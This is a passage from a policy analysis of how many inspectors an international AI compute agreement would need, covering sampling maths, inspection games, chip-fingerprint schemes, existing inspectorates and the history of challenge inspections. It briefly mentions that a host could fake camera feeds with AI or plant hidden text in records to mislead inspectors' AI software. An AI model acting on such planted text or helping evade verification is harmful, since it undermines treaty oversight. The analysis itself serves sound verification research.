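| Ten inspectors for seven days | 190 | 13,300 | 605 |
| Three months to finish | 190 | 7,600 | 115 |
| One working week to finish | 190 | 7,600 | 1,520 |

The deadline and the work done at each site make the most difference, followed by the number of sites. The level of certainty matters less, since raising the chance of visiting the cheating site from 95% to 99% takes only eight more visits. Inspectors would already visit nearly every site to reach 95%.

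The size and length of a visit are also the least certain assumptions, since nobody has run inspections like these. The row with ten inspectors for seven days is based on an IAEA estimate, cited in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), that a full stocktaking at a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days. A 14-day visit would double the inspector-days in that row.

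The number of inspectors needed depends on how thoroughly they check each chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a scheme for US export controls in which inspectors compare the number of chips and their serial numbers with the company's reports and photograph the equipment. A team could probably do hundreds of such checks in a day. Shavit envisions a more thorough examination, including a search for tampering, and assumes that an inspector could manage at least 1,000 chips a year. At 1,000 a year, or four or five per working day, 300 chips would take about 66 inspector-days. With two days of travel for each of eight people, a visit would take 82 inspector-days instead of 40, and the one-month surge would need about 700 people.

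A surge of 190 visits in a month would far exceed the rate of inspections under the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, which provided for 18 a year on each side, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). It would be closer to the workload of the IAEA, which carried out about 2,900 inspections a year worldwide in 2019 and 2020, or roughly 240 a month.

### What a single visit can miss

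All these numbers hold only if the violation is visible when inspectors arrive. That is a reasonable assumption for a missing chip or an extra cable, but a forbidden workload may run only some of the time. A brief visit will usually miss one that runs a tenth of the time. Inspectors would need to make 29 randomly timed visits to the same site for a 95% chance of catching it in progress, since 0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times is just under 0.05. Doing that at 200 sites would take 5,800 visits, and completing them in a single month would take more than 10,000 people. Longer stays would help, but an operator might stop the job as soon as inspectors reached the gate.

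Stationing inspectors at the sites permanently would be cheaper. Keeping two inspectors at each of the 200 sites day and night would take about 1,680 people working 40-hour weeks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* includes continuous presence as an option, mainly to catch violations such as tampering with hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would use inspectors and tamper-proof cameras to verify how chips are used. If the available methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved means would continually confirm that they stayed off.

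### Choosing when to visit

If there are too few inspectors for a permanent presence, they can at least make their visits unpredictable. A host state that knows the dates can cheat on all the other days. If inspectors secretly pick three weeks out of twelve and the host must choose the week of its violation in advance, the inspectors have a 25% chance of catching it.

The host can usually count visits. Once inspectors have made their third and last visit, it knows it can cheat in the remaining weeks without being inspected. Dresher (1962, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*) analysed this problem for the RAND Corporation as a game between an inspector with a fixed number of inspections and a state that may want to cheat. Dresher had in mind checks on weapons factories and on seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests.

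The simplest version has two weeks and one visit. The host gains 1 point if it cheats undetected, loses 1 if inspectors catch it, and gets nothing if it complies. Choosing the week by coin toss is a mistake, because the host can comply in the first week and see whether inspectors visit. Half the time they do, and the host can cheat safely in the second week. Otherwise it complies again, so it gains half a point on average.

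Inspectors do better if they visit in the first week with a probability of one third and otherwise wait for the second. If the host cheats in the first week, it has a two-thirds chance of gaining a point and a one-third chance of losing one, for an average gain of one third of a point. If it waits, it has a one-third chance of being able to cheat in the second week without being inspected, so its average gain is the same. If inspectors announced the date, the host would gain a full point.

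von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution that includes Dresher's game as a special case. With m visits over n weeks, the host's average gain from one attempted violation is

C(n − 1, m) / (C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m))

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m weeks out of n. Over four weeks, one visit leaves the host with an average gain of 0.6, two visits with 0.27 and three with 0.07. A heavier penalty also helps. If being caught costs the host ten times what it would gain by cheating, its average gain in the two-week game falls from one third to one twelfth.

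Later work dropped Dresher's assumption that one side's loss is exactly the other's gain. Michael Maschler showed in the 1960s that inspectors benefit from publicly committing to a random schedule, announcing the probabilities but not the dates. In von Stengel's version of this result, the host then complies as long as inspectors have visits left. For a surge, this suggests keeping at least one visit in reserve until the repair is complete, and that a fixed quota of visits is risky if the host can see when inspectors have used it up.

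Large training runs are easier to catch than the one-week violations in these games because they last longer. The sampling rule applies to weeks as well as chips. If a run occupies eight weeks out of twelve and inspectors visit in two different, randomly chosen weeks, there is a 91% chance that at least one visit falls during the run. But an operator can save a checkpoint, stop the run and resume it after the inspectors leave. A surprise visit then helps only if the inspectors arrive before the operator can clear away the evidence.

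### Shavit's plan for sampling chips

Shavit's 2023 proposal addresses the timing problem by having each chip record memory fingerprints, like those described earlier, between visits. The chip would do this at random moments, on average once every ten days, so a chip used for 30 days on a forbidden run would have about a 95% chance of recording at least one fingerprint of it. Inspectors would pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the fingerprints to compare with the declared runs and check for tampering. They could visit the data centre or have the servers brought to a neutral site.

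Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to check each year, in a world with 10 million H100s, to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end. They would have to check 2.4 million chips for a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, 77,000 for a run of about 10²⁵ operations, and 6,000 for one of 1.27 × 10²⁶. The number falls because larger runs use more chips.

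A separate estimate assumed future chips three times as fast as the H100 and a total stock equal to 30 million H100s. Catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would then take 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors at 1,000 checks per inspector, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate placed that stock several years in the future, but the world had about two thirds of it by May 2026.

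The estimate of 232 inspectors probably leaves out much of the time needed to visit sites. Spread over 200 sites, 232,000 checks a year come to almost 100 per site each month. Monthly visits to every site, at 40 inspector-days per visit, would require about 436 full-time inspectors, assuming 220 working days a year. Bringing the servers to a central place would save inspectors' travel but would mean moving thousands of servers a month.

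Inspectors could not rely on this scheme unchanged during a surge, because the fingerprints depend on the chip's security features. Shavit expected that a state with unlimited physical access could defeat those features, and relied on inspectors to notice the damage. But an attack like the 2025 one on Intel and AMD servers may leave no damage.

Later in 2023, Baker applied similar arithmetic to a hypothetical stock of 2.5 billion AI chips. If a serious violation required using 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting it. Baker concluded that the direct costs would be roughly similar to or lower than those of nuclear inspection, but called the figures extremely rough.

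More recent proposals rely less on examining chips by hand. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as usable today but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The network taps and re-running described earlier randomly sample pieces of recorded work. If a record has a million pieces and 1,000 are false, the rule calls for about 3,000 checks. A trusted computer on the site could carry these out, so inspectors would not need to visit a rack for each one.

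### When the formulas fail

The sampling rule assumes that the list of sites is complete, because a site missing from it cannot be selected. To find hidden sites, inspectors would have to search a much larger set of places where chips could be.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates how many inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden cluster within two years. If a state carries out a run of 10²⁵ operations in a single cluster of 2,048 chips, 329 inspections a year would be enough. If it uses 13 much smaller clusters, about 24,000 a year would be needed. These figures fit the sampling rule if there are roughly 700 possible hiding places for the large cluster and 234,000 for the small ones. Small clusters are harder to find because they can be hidden in many more places.

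Very large violations are easier to find. In one case, a state needs nearly 34,000 small clusters for a run of 10²⁷ operations, so ten inspections a year are enough. Raising the target from 95% to 99% requires about 1.4 times as many inspections. All the estimates assume that inspectors always recognise a hidden cluster when they inspect one.

The choice of sites also has to be random, or at least outside the host's control. Inspectors can visit all of the largest sites and choose randomly among the rest. But if the host can postpone some visits by citing building work or a security problem, the sites that inspectors reach are no longer a random sample. The chance that the 190 visits reach the cheating site would then fall below 95% by an unknown amount.

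Finally, inspectors may not recognise a violation when they see one. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which is about searching satellites for nuclear warheads, accounts for this by giving each inspection a fixed chance of recognising a warhead. The same adjustment affects sites and chips very differently. If inspectors recognise violations 80% of the time, visiting 190 of 200 sites gives a 76% chance of detecting a cheating site, and visiting every site once gives only 80%. With chips, inspectors can make up for the same 80% recognition rate by checking about 374 instead of 300.

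That works for chips only if the mistakes are independent. If the host has prepared all the bad chips to pass the same test, inspectors could check every chip in the building and find none of the bad ones.

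## Finding and training enough inspectors

On the earlier starting assumptions, a one-month surge would require between 345 and 384 inspectors. No organisation employs such a group to inspect AI data centres. The nearest equivalents are the international inspectorates for chemical weapons and nuclear material, and the US agency that checks where exported AI chips have gone, but all three are already busy.

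### The inspectors who exist today

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has about 100 inspectors, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. In its latest budget decision, the OPCW (2025) approved 210 inspections of chemical industry sites for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Its 2026 budget is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification.

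The Indian delegation pointed out in the OPCW's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) that 241 was the established number before the pandemic, so the organisation will have needed until 2027 to get back to it. The budget decision also lists 32 member states in arrears and notes that the organisation relies on a reserve fund to cover cash shortfalls. An inspectorate in this position could not hire hundreds of people at short notice.

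The OPCW's work in Syria shows how an inspectorate copes with a large extra task. The OPCW (2026) reported that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the country's chemical weapons programme, all of which need to be visited and assessed. Between March 2025 and the following spring, its staff visited 20, several of them more than once. At that rate, the first visits alone would take more than five years. Staff numbers are probably only part of the reason, since Syria is a difficult country to work in. But member states chose to fund the mission mainly through voluntary contributions, and added only about €440,000 from an old surplus.

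The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, is much larger. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, and its verification work costs roughly €150 million a year. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The one-month surge in the starting case takes 7,600 inspector-days, more than half of that annual total. The IAEA could lend a few experienced team leaders, but lending enough people to carry out the surge would force it to stop most of its nuclear inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against giving the IAEA the job and propose a new organisation modelled partly on the OPCW.

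### What the United States can check abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, has the most relevant experience. Its officers visit foreign companies to check that American goods, including AI chips, are where they should be and are being used as declared. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that the bureau had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025 and wanted 30. A year later, the bureau's head, Kessler, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that it had 25 enforcement officials abroad and was asking for 65. Even 65 would be about a sixth of the people needed for the one-month surge, and they would also have to cover every other controlled product.

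The bureau recorded 2,988 checks on foreign buyers in the two years to September 2023, or about 1,500 a year, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026). Each check concerns a single transaction, which may be one crate of electronics, so it is a different kind of job from inspecting a hall with 100,000 chips.

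From 2020 to 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security selected between 62 and 238 shipments a year for checks after delivery in China and Hong Kong. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that officers had never carried out 23 of these checks, and that managers learned of this only from the auditors. Another 76 stayed open in the computer system for months or years, mostly because nobody had rated the results and sent them to a supervisor.

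More travelling inspectors would not have prevented these failures, which happened in the office. The earlier audit found that only eight specialists chose the checks and kept the records. They relied heavily on spreadsheets and manual searches through millions of shipping records. One looked back 12 months for suspicious shipments and another up to five years, and most did not know about or use the bureau's guidelines. A surge in inspections would also need office staff to select sites, book travel and follow up discrepancies, and their numbers would have to grow with the inspection teams.

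The Bureau of Industry and Security's workload is also rising. From November 2026, its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for some US-owned companies. More licences mean more buyers that inspectors should visit. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan, although its funded posts had grown from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024.

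### The skills a team needs

Few people can trace a data centre's cabling, look for tampering inside a server and also re-run part of a training job, so a team has to combine specialists. The table shows one possible team of eight and how many people 48 such teams would need.

| Role | Per team | For 48 teams | Likely sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with inspection experience | 1 | 48 | OPCW, IAEA, arms control agencies |
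| Data-centre engineers, for cabling, power and cooling | 2 | 96 | Operators and building contractors |
| Hardware security specialist | 1 | 48 | Chipmakers, universities, security firms |
| Machine learning engineer, to read code and re-run work | 1 | 48 | AI companies and universities |
| Auditors, to compare chips with records | 2 | 96 | Accounting firms, customs and export control agencies |
| Interpreter who knows the technical vocabulary | 1 | 48 | Governments and translation companies |

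Engineers and auditors should be the easiest to find, because both professions are large and most of their inspection tasks would resemble their ordinary work. They would mainly need training in sealing equipment, recording evidence and dealing with a host that may be hiding something.

Hardware security specialists are probably the scarcest. Small research teams found the attestation flaws described earlier, and few people could confirm by examining a circuit board that nobody had exploited one. When such a flaw becomes public, chipmakers and cloud companies also need these specialists to repair it. Intelligence agencies employ more of them, but a host state would have good reason to keep those people out of its data centres. The parties could reduce the number needed by placing specialists in a few laboratories to examine photographs and sampled parts from several inspection teams. If one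 specialist could support four teams, the surge would need 12 specialists instead of 48.

The agreement might also need interpreters who can discuss network switches and checkpoint files in both English and Mandarin. A mistranslated answer about what a cable is for could waste a day or start a dispute.

If the surge in inspections applies to both sides, each state has to send inspectors abroad and also provide escorts at home. The escorts have to understand the equipment well enough to answer questions and protect secrets. Both groups would come from the same small pool of specialists.

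### Pay and length of service

Governments would have to compete with the AI industry for some inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at the leading edge of AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, or roughly 4 to 38 times as much. Existing inspectorates avoid this problem because they recruit from fields with fewer well-paid private-sector jobs.

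The comparison may exaggerate the difficulty for a surge. Hiring 48 engineers at $500,000 each would cost $24 million for a full year, which is a lot for an organisation like the OPCW but little for governments protecting an agreement of this importance. At $3 million each, they would cost $144 million. However, most teams do not need someone who could design a leading model. Re-running a declared segment of training according to a written procedure is more like operating a large computer system, which many more people are qualified to do. A few of the most expensive engineers could write the procedures and take calls from teams that found something odd.

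AI companies could lend engineers and keep paying their salaries, but the host state could fairly object. An engineer from one company might spend a week reading a competitor's code, and one sent to their own employer's data centre would have an obvious reason to overlook problems.

The OPCW generally limits its staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a brain drain. Under that cap, at least 14 of every 100 inspectors would have to leave each year on average. The cap would help in a surge, however, because an AI inspectorate with 100 inspectors would have at least 140 former inspectors after its first decade or so, and could ask some of them to return.

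Former inspectors' knowledge would date quickly, though. Inspection procedures for chemical weapons have largely held up since 1997 because the weapons have not fundamentally changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI inspection procedures to need continual revision because AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. An inspector who left four years ago would still know how to run an inspection but might not recognise the servers. A reserve of former staff would need regular refresher courses, perhaps every year.

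### Earlier surges

Inspectorates have grown quickly before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987, agreeing to destroy a class of missiles. In January 1988 the US government created the On-Site Inspection Agency, which had to find nearly all its staff. It recruited heavily from the armed services and looked especially for Russian speakers, since at least two members of each team had to speak the host's language. That spring its teams practised at American bases.

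The treaty entered into force on 1 June. Baseline inspections, to check each side's declared missiles and sites, ran from 1 July to 29 August. In those 60 days, teams of up to ten Americans visited about 130 Soviet sites. The agency also escorted Soviet teams around about 30 American sites and had to staff a permanent post outside a Soviet missile factory.

It managed this with a little over five months of preparation, but it had two advantages that a surge in AI inspections might lack. The treaty fixed the timetable, so everyone knew roughly when the work would begin and how long it would last, whereas flaws in attestation emerge without warning. The two governments had also exchanged detailed lists of sites and missiles when they signed, so planners could decide months ahead which team would go where.

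The UN inspections in Iraq were closer to an emergency. The Security Council created a new commission, UNMOVIC, in December 1999, a year after its predecessor had left the country. Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years. During that time, UNMOVIC built a small headquarters staff, studied its predecessor's files and trained outside experts, who then went back to their normal jobs. By late 2002 it could call on roughly 300 trained people.

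The Security Council demanded immediate access in Iraq in Resolution 1441 of 8 November 2002, and inspections began on 27 November. Two months later Hans Blix, who led the UN inspection body UNMOVIC, told the Council that it had grown from nothing to 260 staff in Iraq. About 100 were inspectors, and the others included air crews, interpreters, security guards and medical staff. UNMOVIC's inspectors had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites by the time the UN withdrew them on 18 March 2003, just before the invasion. The IAEA ran its own nuclear inspections during the same period.

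That is about 200 inspections a month, slightly more than the 190 visits in the starting case, with fewer than a third as many inspectors. The work in Iraq was somewhat easier, because inspectors lived in a single country, had helicopters and could often finish with a site in a day, while a team checking hundreds of AI chips and their cabling would need longer. Still, the comparison suggests that the parties could avoid a lot of travel by basing teams in the host state for the whole surge.

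Only 88 of the 411 sites were new to UN inspectors. They had files on the rest going back to 1991, so a team could arrive with some idea of the layout and of what earlier visitors had found. An AI inspectorate could prepare similar files during routine inspections so that later teams would not have to spend part of each visit finding their way around.

UNMOVIC also had secure funding, because it received a share of Iraq's oil revenue under a UN programme. The parties to an AI agreement could create a similar fund in advance. Otherwise, they would be arguing over funding in the weeks when they most needed inspectors.

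In 2020 the IAEA had enough inspectors but could not get them to the sites, because the pandemic had stopped most commercial flights. It chartered aircraft for the first time and flew 78 inspectors and technical staff to four countries between March and May, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States paid extra for these flights. Inspectors already based in the agency's regional offices in Canada and Japan carried out 71 inspections over the same months.

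Organising the flights took weeks rather than months or years, but the agency did not have to recruit or train anyone. Its inspectors already knew the facilities, and the host states had long accepted their visits. Aircraft and money were the quickest things to add. The three European governments contributed €750,000 towards the extra costs of visits to Iran, a small fraction of the cost of building up a new group of inspectors.

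In all three cases, the slow work of choosing and training people was finished before the first inspection. If repairing attestation takes about four months, an agency that started recruiting on the day of the failure and took as long as the Americans did in 1988 would send out its first team after the repair.

### Keeping people in reserve

A permanent staff of 384 would spend most of its time waiting for a failure, so the parties would probably want a reserve. The best precedent is UNMOVIC's roster of people who had other jobs but had taken the training course and agreed to come when called. Nobody knows how many people on a new roster would come. If half are free in a given month, the parties need 768 people on the roster to fill 384 places. Training each of them for two weeks a year would take 7,680 working days, slightly more than the surge itself. That may still be worthwhile, especially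 if the training consists of real routine inspections.

The OPCW also prepares for emergencies by training its permanent inspectors for several kinds of mission. According to the OPCW's *Inspectorate Division*, the same pool handles planned inspections, challenge inspections and investigations of alleged chemical attacks, with support from a round-the-clock situation centre. This gives the organisation flexibility, keeps inspectors in practice and costs little extra. But it doesn't add inspectors, so anyone the OPCW sends to an emergency is unavailable for planned work.

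### Inspectors lent by governments

Governments could instead lend their own officials when a surge begins. In an agreement between two states, all inspections might work this way. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties and found that bilateral treaties use inspectors from the other party 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international institution about 47% of the time. A state can send its own officials quickly. It also knows that they are loyal to it, and between rivals that loyalty may be what makes their findings believable at home.

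The inspected country may suspect that experts lent by other governments are spies. UNMOVIC's predecessor in Iraq depended heavily on experts whom governments lent and paid, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used its work to spy on the Iraqi government. For this reason, the Security Council had UNMOVIC employ its inspectors directly. AI data centres would attract intelligence services even more, since a lent hardware specialist might learn things about a rival's chips that have nothing to do with the agreement.

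Host states usually have some right to reject individual inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has 30 days to object after it receives a list of names, and anyone it does not reject counts as accepted. It can also object later, but once it has been notified of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that inspection's team. Nuclear safeguards agreements give states more freedom. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced IAEA inspectors. The agency said this removed about a third of its core group in the country.

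A host could badly weaken a surge by rejecting very few inspectors. If 12 hardware security specialists support all 48 teams, rejecting six of them removes only 1 or 2% of the inspectors but half of the capacity to look for tampering. UNMOVIC did not have this problem, because Resolution 1441 let it choose its own teams. However, the Security Council imposed those terms on a state it had already found in breach of its obligations, and the United States and China would be very unlikely to accept them. They could instead agree to approve a long list of names before any failure, with at least two or three spare people for each scarce skill, but the host would then know years ahead whom to watch or try to recruit.

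### Private auditors

Private firms could provide many more inspectors. For the scheme for checking exported chips described earlier, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends inspections by independent auditors from private companies, accredited by the US government. According to the paper, the Bureau of Industry and Security has too few people, and even the larger budget requested for 2027 probably would not close the gap. No such accreditation system exists yet.

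Auditors are well suited to the more routine parts of a surge, such as checking serial numbers and comparing them with purchase records. Large audit firms already have offices in many countries, and could perhaps move hundreds of staff to this work within weeks if they had a contract in place. Their independence is open to doubt, because an auditor may want future business from the company that owns the data centre, and local employees will still live under the host government after the surge ends. A foreign government would reasonably trust their signatures less than those of its own officials. It could accept them more easily if an international body paid the firm, picked the staff for each site and had its own inspectors repeat a random sample of the checks.

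### Video and software

Remote inspection would reduce the number of people who have to travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes two versions. In one, fixed cameras watch the chips. In the other, a data centre employee carries a camera through the halls while a remote auditor gives instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. The operator cannot predict the instructions, so it cannot simply play a recording.

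Suppose each video inspection takes two people one day, including preparation. If inspectors travelled to the 100 most important sites and checked the other 90 by video, the surge would take 4,180 inspector-days instead of 7,600, or 190 people for a month. But the same paper rates remote video as less effective than a visit, and warns that AI can generate a convincing false picture of a compliant hall in real time. One safeguard it proposes is a camera that proves its identity with a cryptographic key stored in its hardware, but that hardware could have the same flaw as the chips. The paper also suggests placing each camera in view of another and combining cameras with laser scanners, so that a cheat would have to deceive several kinds of sensor at once.

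Another way to avoid travel is to have owners deliver chips for inspection. An inspectorate could pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres replace broken chips all the time, so they already have staff and procedures for removing them. Somebody would still have to receive the chips and check that they were genuine, and inspectors would not learn what a chip was doing before an engineer unplugged it.

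Software could do much of the inspectors' reading. The mission to Syria collected about 6,000 documents in 2025 and then received another 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. Checking the logs, purchase records and staff lists of 190 data centres could easily involve more. AI systems can compare such records and flag contradictions far faster than the export control specialists can with spreadsheets, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* predicts that they will automate much of the document review it proposes.

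The IAEA already does something similar with public information. Its software gathers news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and an AI tool ranks them by likely relevance to nuclear safeguards. Analysts then confirm or discard each item by hand (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). This takes each analyst five minutes to an hour a day.

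AI used for inspection would be reading records supplied by the suspect. A capable operator could use its own AI to make thousands of false documents consistent with one another, or hide text in them to mislead the inspectors' software. Each government might also suspect the other's model of overlooking certain things. Both could run their own models on the same records in a sealed room at the site and compare the results. Human inspectors could then follow up any discrepancy at the racks.

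## How often states and agencies have used the right to demand an inspection

States and agencies have hardly ever used their right to demand extra inspections under chemical and nuclear treaties. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have not requested a single challenge inspection in more than 29 years. The IAEA is known to have sought special inspections in two countries: Romania, which had asked for one, and North Korea, which refused. Parties to an AI agreement might be just as reluctant to use a right to surge inspections.

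### The right to a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives every member state the right to request a challenge inspection of any other member. The inspection can cover any site, declared or not, on that member's territory or in any other place it controls. The requesting state must describe its concern and supply the information behind it, but it need not be a victim of the suspected violation. The OPCW then sends its own inspectors. The host may protect secrets unrelated to the convention, but it has no right to refuse the inspection.

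Article IX also encourages states to talk first. A government that receives a question about its compliance has ten days to answer. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can ask the question on another state's behalf and have experts examine the available information. States can skip these steps and demand an inspection immediately, which gives a violator less time to clear the site. But Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, summarised a workshop of 28 experts from eight countries, who thought that many governments would be insulted by a request that came without private talks.

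The Council can stop a challenge inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members (31 votes) decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. The two states in the dispute may not vote. Because the threshold is a share of all members, abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting for the inspection.

The Council needs a two-thirds majority for most other decisions of substance (Trapp, 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). If a challenge inspection needed that majority, which is 28 votes, 14 members could prevent one by withholding their votes. Under the actual rule, an accused state can stop an inspection only if 31 other governments vote against it.

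After the inspection, the Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right, and if so can consider making it pay some of the cost. Still, a request is legally easy to make and very hard to block.

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Nor had any member requested an investigation of alleged use, a related procedure for states that believe they have been attacked with chemical weapons. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker, February 2026) confirmed that challenge inspections remained unused. Press reports about the OPCW from October and November 2026 mention no request, though a first one would be major news.

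The organisation still prepares for a demanded inspection, so a lack of trained people does not explain why nobody has requested one. It held a workshop on both procedures for 16 people in December 2024, and 13 inspectors practised with real chemical agents in Slovakia in May 2025.

### Disputes that could have led to a request

The United States has accused Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention since the treaty's early years. Iran denied the early accusations. In January 2002 John Bolton, then the US official in charge of arms control, called challenge inspections an indispensable tool and rejected the view that requesting one was an abuse of power, but the United States still did not request one. Since 2018 it has formally found Iran in breach, alleging an undeclared stockpile, undeclared production facilities and transfers of chemical weapons.

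Stricker works for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, and relies mainly on US and Israeli assessments. These may be wrong, but the US government was confident enough in its own findings to publish them, and a challenge inspection could have tested them. In June 2025 Israel bombed a research complex where it said Iran was developing such weapons. Israel could not have requested an inspection there because it has never ratified the convention, but the United States could have.

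Tucker records that by 2002 Cuba had accused the United States of violating the convention at the Guantánamo Bay naval base. The base is on Cuban soil but under American control, a situation Article IX covers. Cuba did not ask for an inspection either, so powerful states and American allies are not the only ones reluctant to do so.

The most striking case is Syria in 2018. On 7 April a helicopter dropped a chlorine bomb on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead. Any intelligence precise enough for choosing missile targets would also have shown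 inspectors where to go.

OPCW inspectors had already been to one of the three sites, the Barzah research centre near Damascus. The Executive Council had decided in 2016 that they should visit it twice a year. The two most recent inspections, the later of them in November 2017, had found no sign of a violation. Greengarden gives several reasons to be cautious about these findings. Syria had postponed the first visit and had more than five weeks' warning, the inspectors did not see every area, and the OPCW's reports were vague about what they had tested for. Any chlorine they found would also have been hard to interpret, because it has many legal uses.

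A challenge inspection might therefore have produced another inconclusive report. It also could not have shown that using chemical weapons has consequences, which the three governments said was their aim. Greengarden's case better supports finding out what was at Barzah before destroying it than the claim that an inspection could have replaced the strikes.

The governments involved in more recent disputes have not requested a challenge inspection under Article IX either. Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 poisoning of a former Russian agent in Salisbury, and Ukraine and its allies accuse Russian forces of using choking agents and riot-control agents at the front. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* supported an investigation led by Ukraine with OPCW expertise. It also called on Sudan's government to publish the findings of its own inquiry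 into reported chemical attacks. According to *Следствие везли* (Fenin, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine and hopes that OPCW experts will visit in 2027.

### What states did in Syria instead

For Syria, states and the OPCW created a series of separate missions, which *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha 2021) describes in detail.

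| Mission | Created | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration Assessment Team | 2014 | Resolve gaps in what Syria had declared | Worked through visits and talks with the government |
| Fact-Finding Mission | 2014 | Establish whether someone had used chemical weapons | Could not say who |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, with the UN | 2015 | Identify those responsible | Russian vetoes ended it in 2017 |
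| Investigation and Identification Team | After a 2018 decision | Identify those responsible in cases the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed | Russia called the decision illegitimate |

The missions had advantages over a challenge inspection. The head of the OPCW could start the Fact-Finding Mission without waiting for a member state to accuse Syria, and Syria agreed to accept it. The OPCW could send this mission at once after the Douma attack, although the team took almost a week to get into the town. The Joint Investigative Mechanism went further than a challenge inspection would have, because it named culprits. In 2017 it held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack and ISIS responsible for a mustard gas attack.

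In 2013 the Executive Council had also created something very like a simplified challenge inspection, which applied only to Syria and required no vote. Any member state could name a site that it linked to the Syrian programme, and OPCW staff would inspect it unless the organisation's head considered this unwarranted or talks could settle the matter. Bertha found no record that anyone ever used this right. Simplifying the procedure was evidently not enough to get states to use it, even in a country where the UN had just found that a large chemical attack had taken place.

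These missions still missed a lot. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) points out that the OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by 2014, but President Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government helped an OPCW team find dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions in May 2026, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September, the first such destruction since 2014.

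A challenge inspection might not have found these weapons earlier, because somebody would have had to know where to look and Assad's government would have had to let the inspectors in. But the OPCW worked with that government for over ten years while it hid munitions, and found them once a later government wanted them found.

### Special inspections for nuclear material

The right to demand a nuclear inspection belongs to the IAEA, not to individual states. Under the standard safeguards agreement it published in 1972, the agency may make a special inspection if it considers that its information, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not enough for it to do its job. It does not have to allege a violation. An inspection is special if it goes beyond the agreed number of routine inspections or reaches places that routine inspectors may not enter.

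The procedure is slightly less absolute than Stricker's claim that a state legally cannot refuse. The IAEA and the state must first consult, and the IAEA needs the state's consent to access additional places. If the state refuses, the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has about 35 member countries, can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to provide it immediately. A state that still refuses is in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the Board can report it to the UN Security Council.

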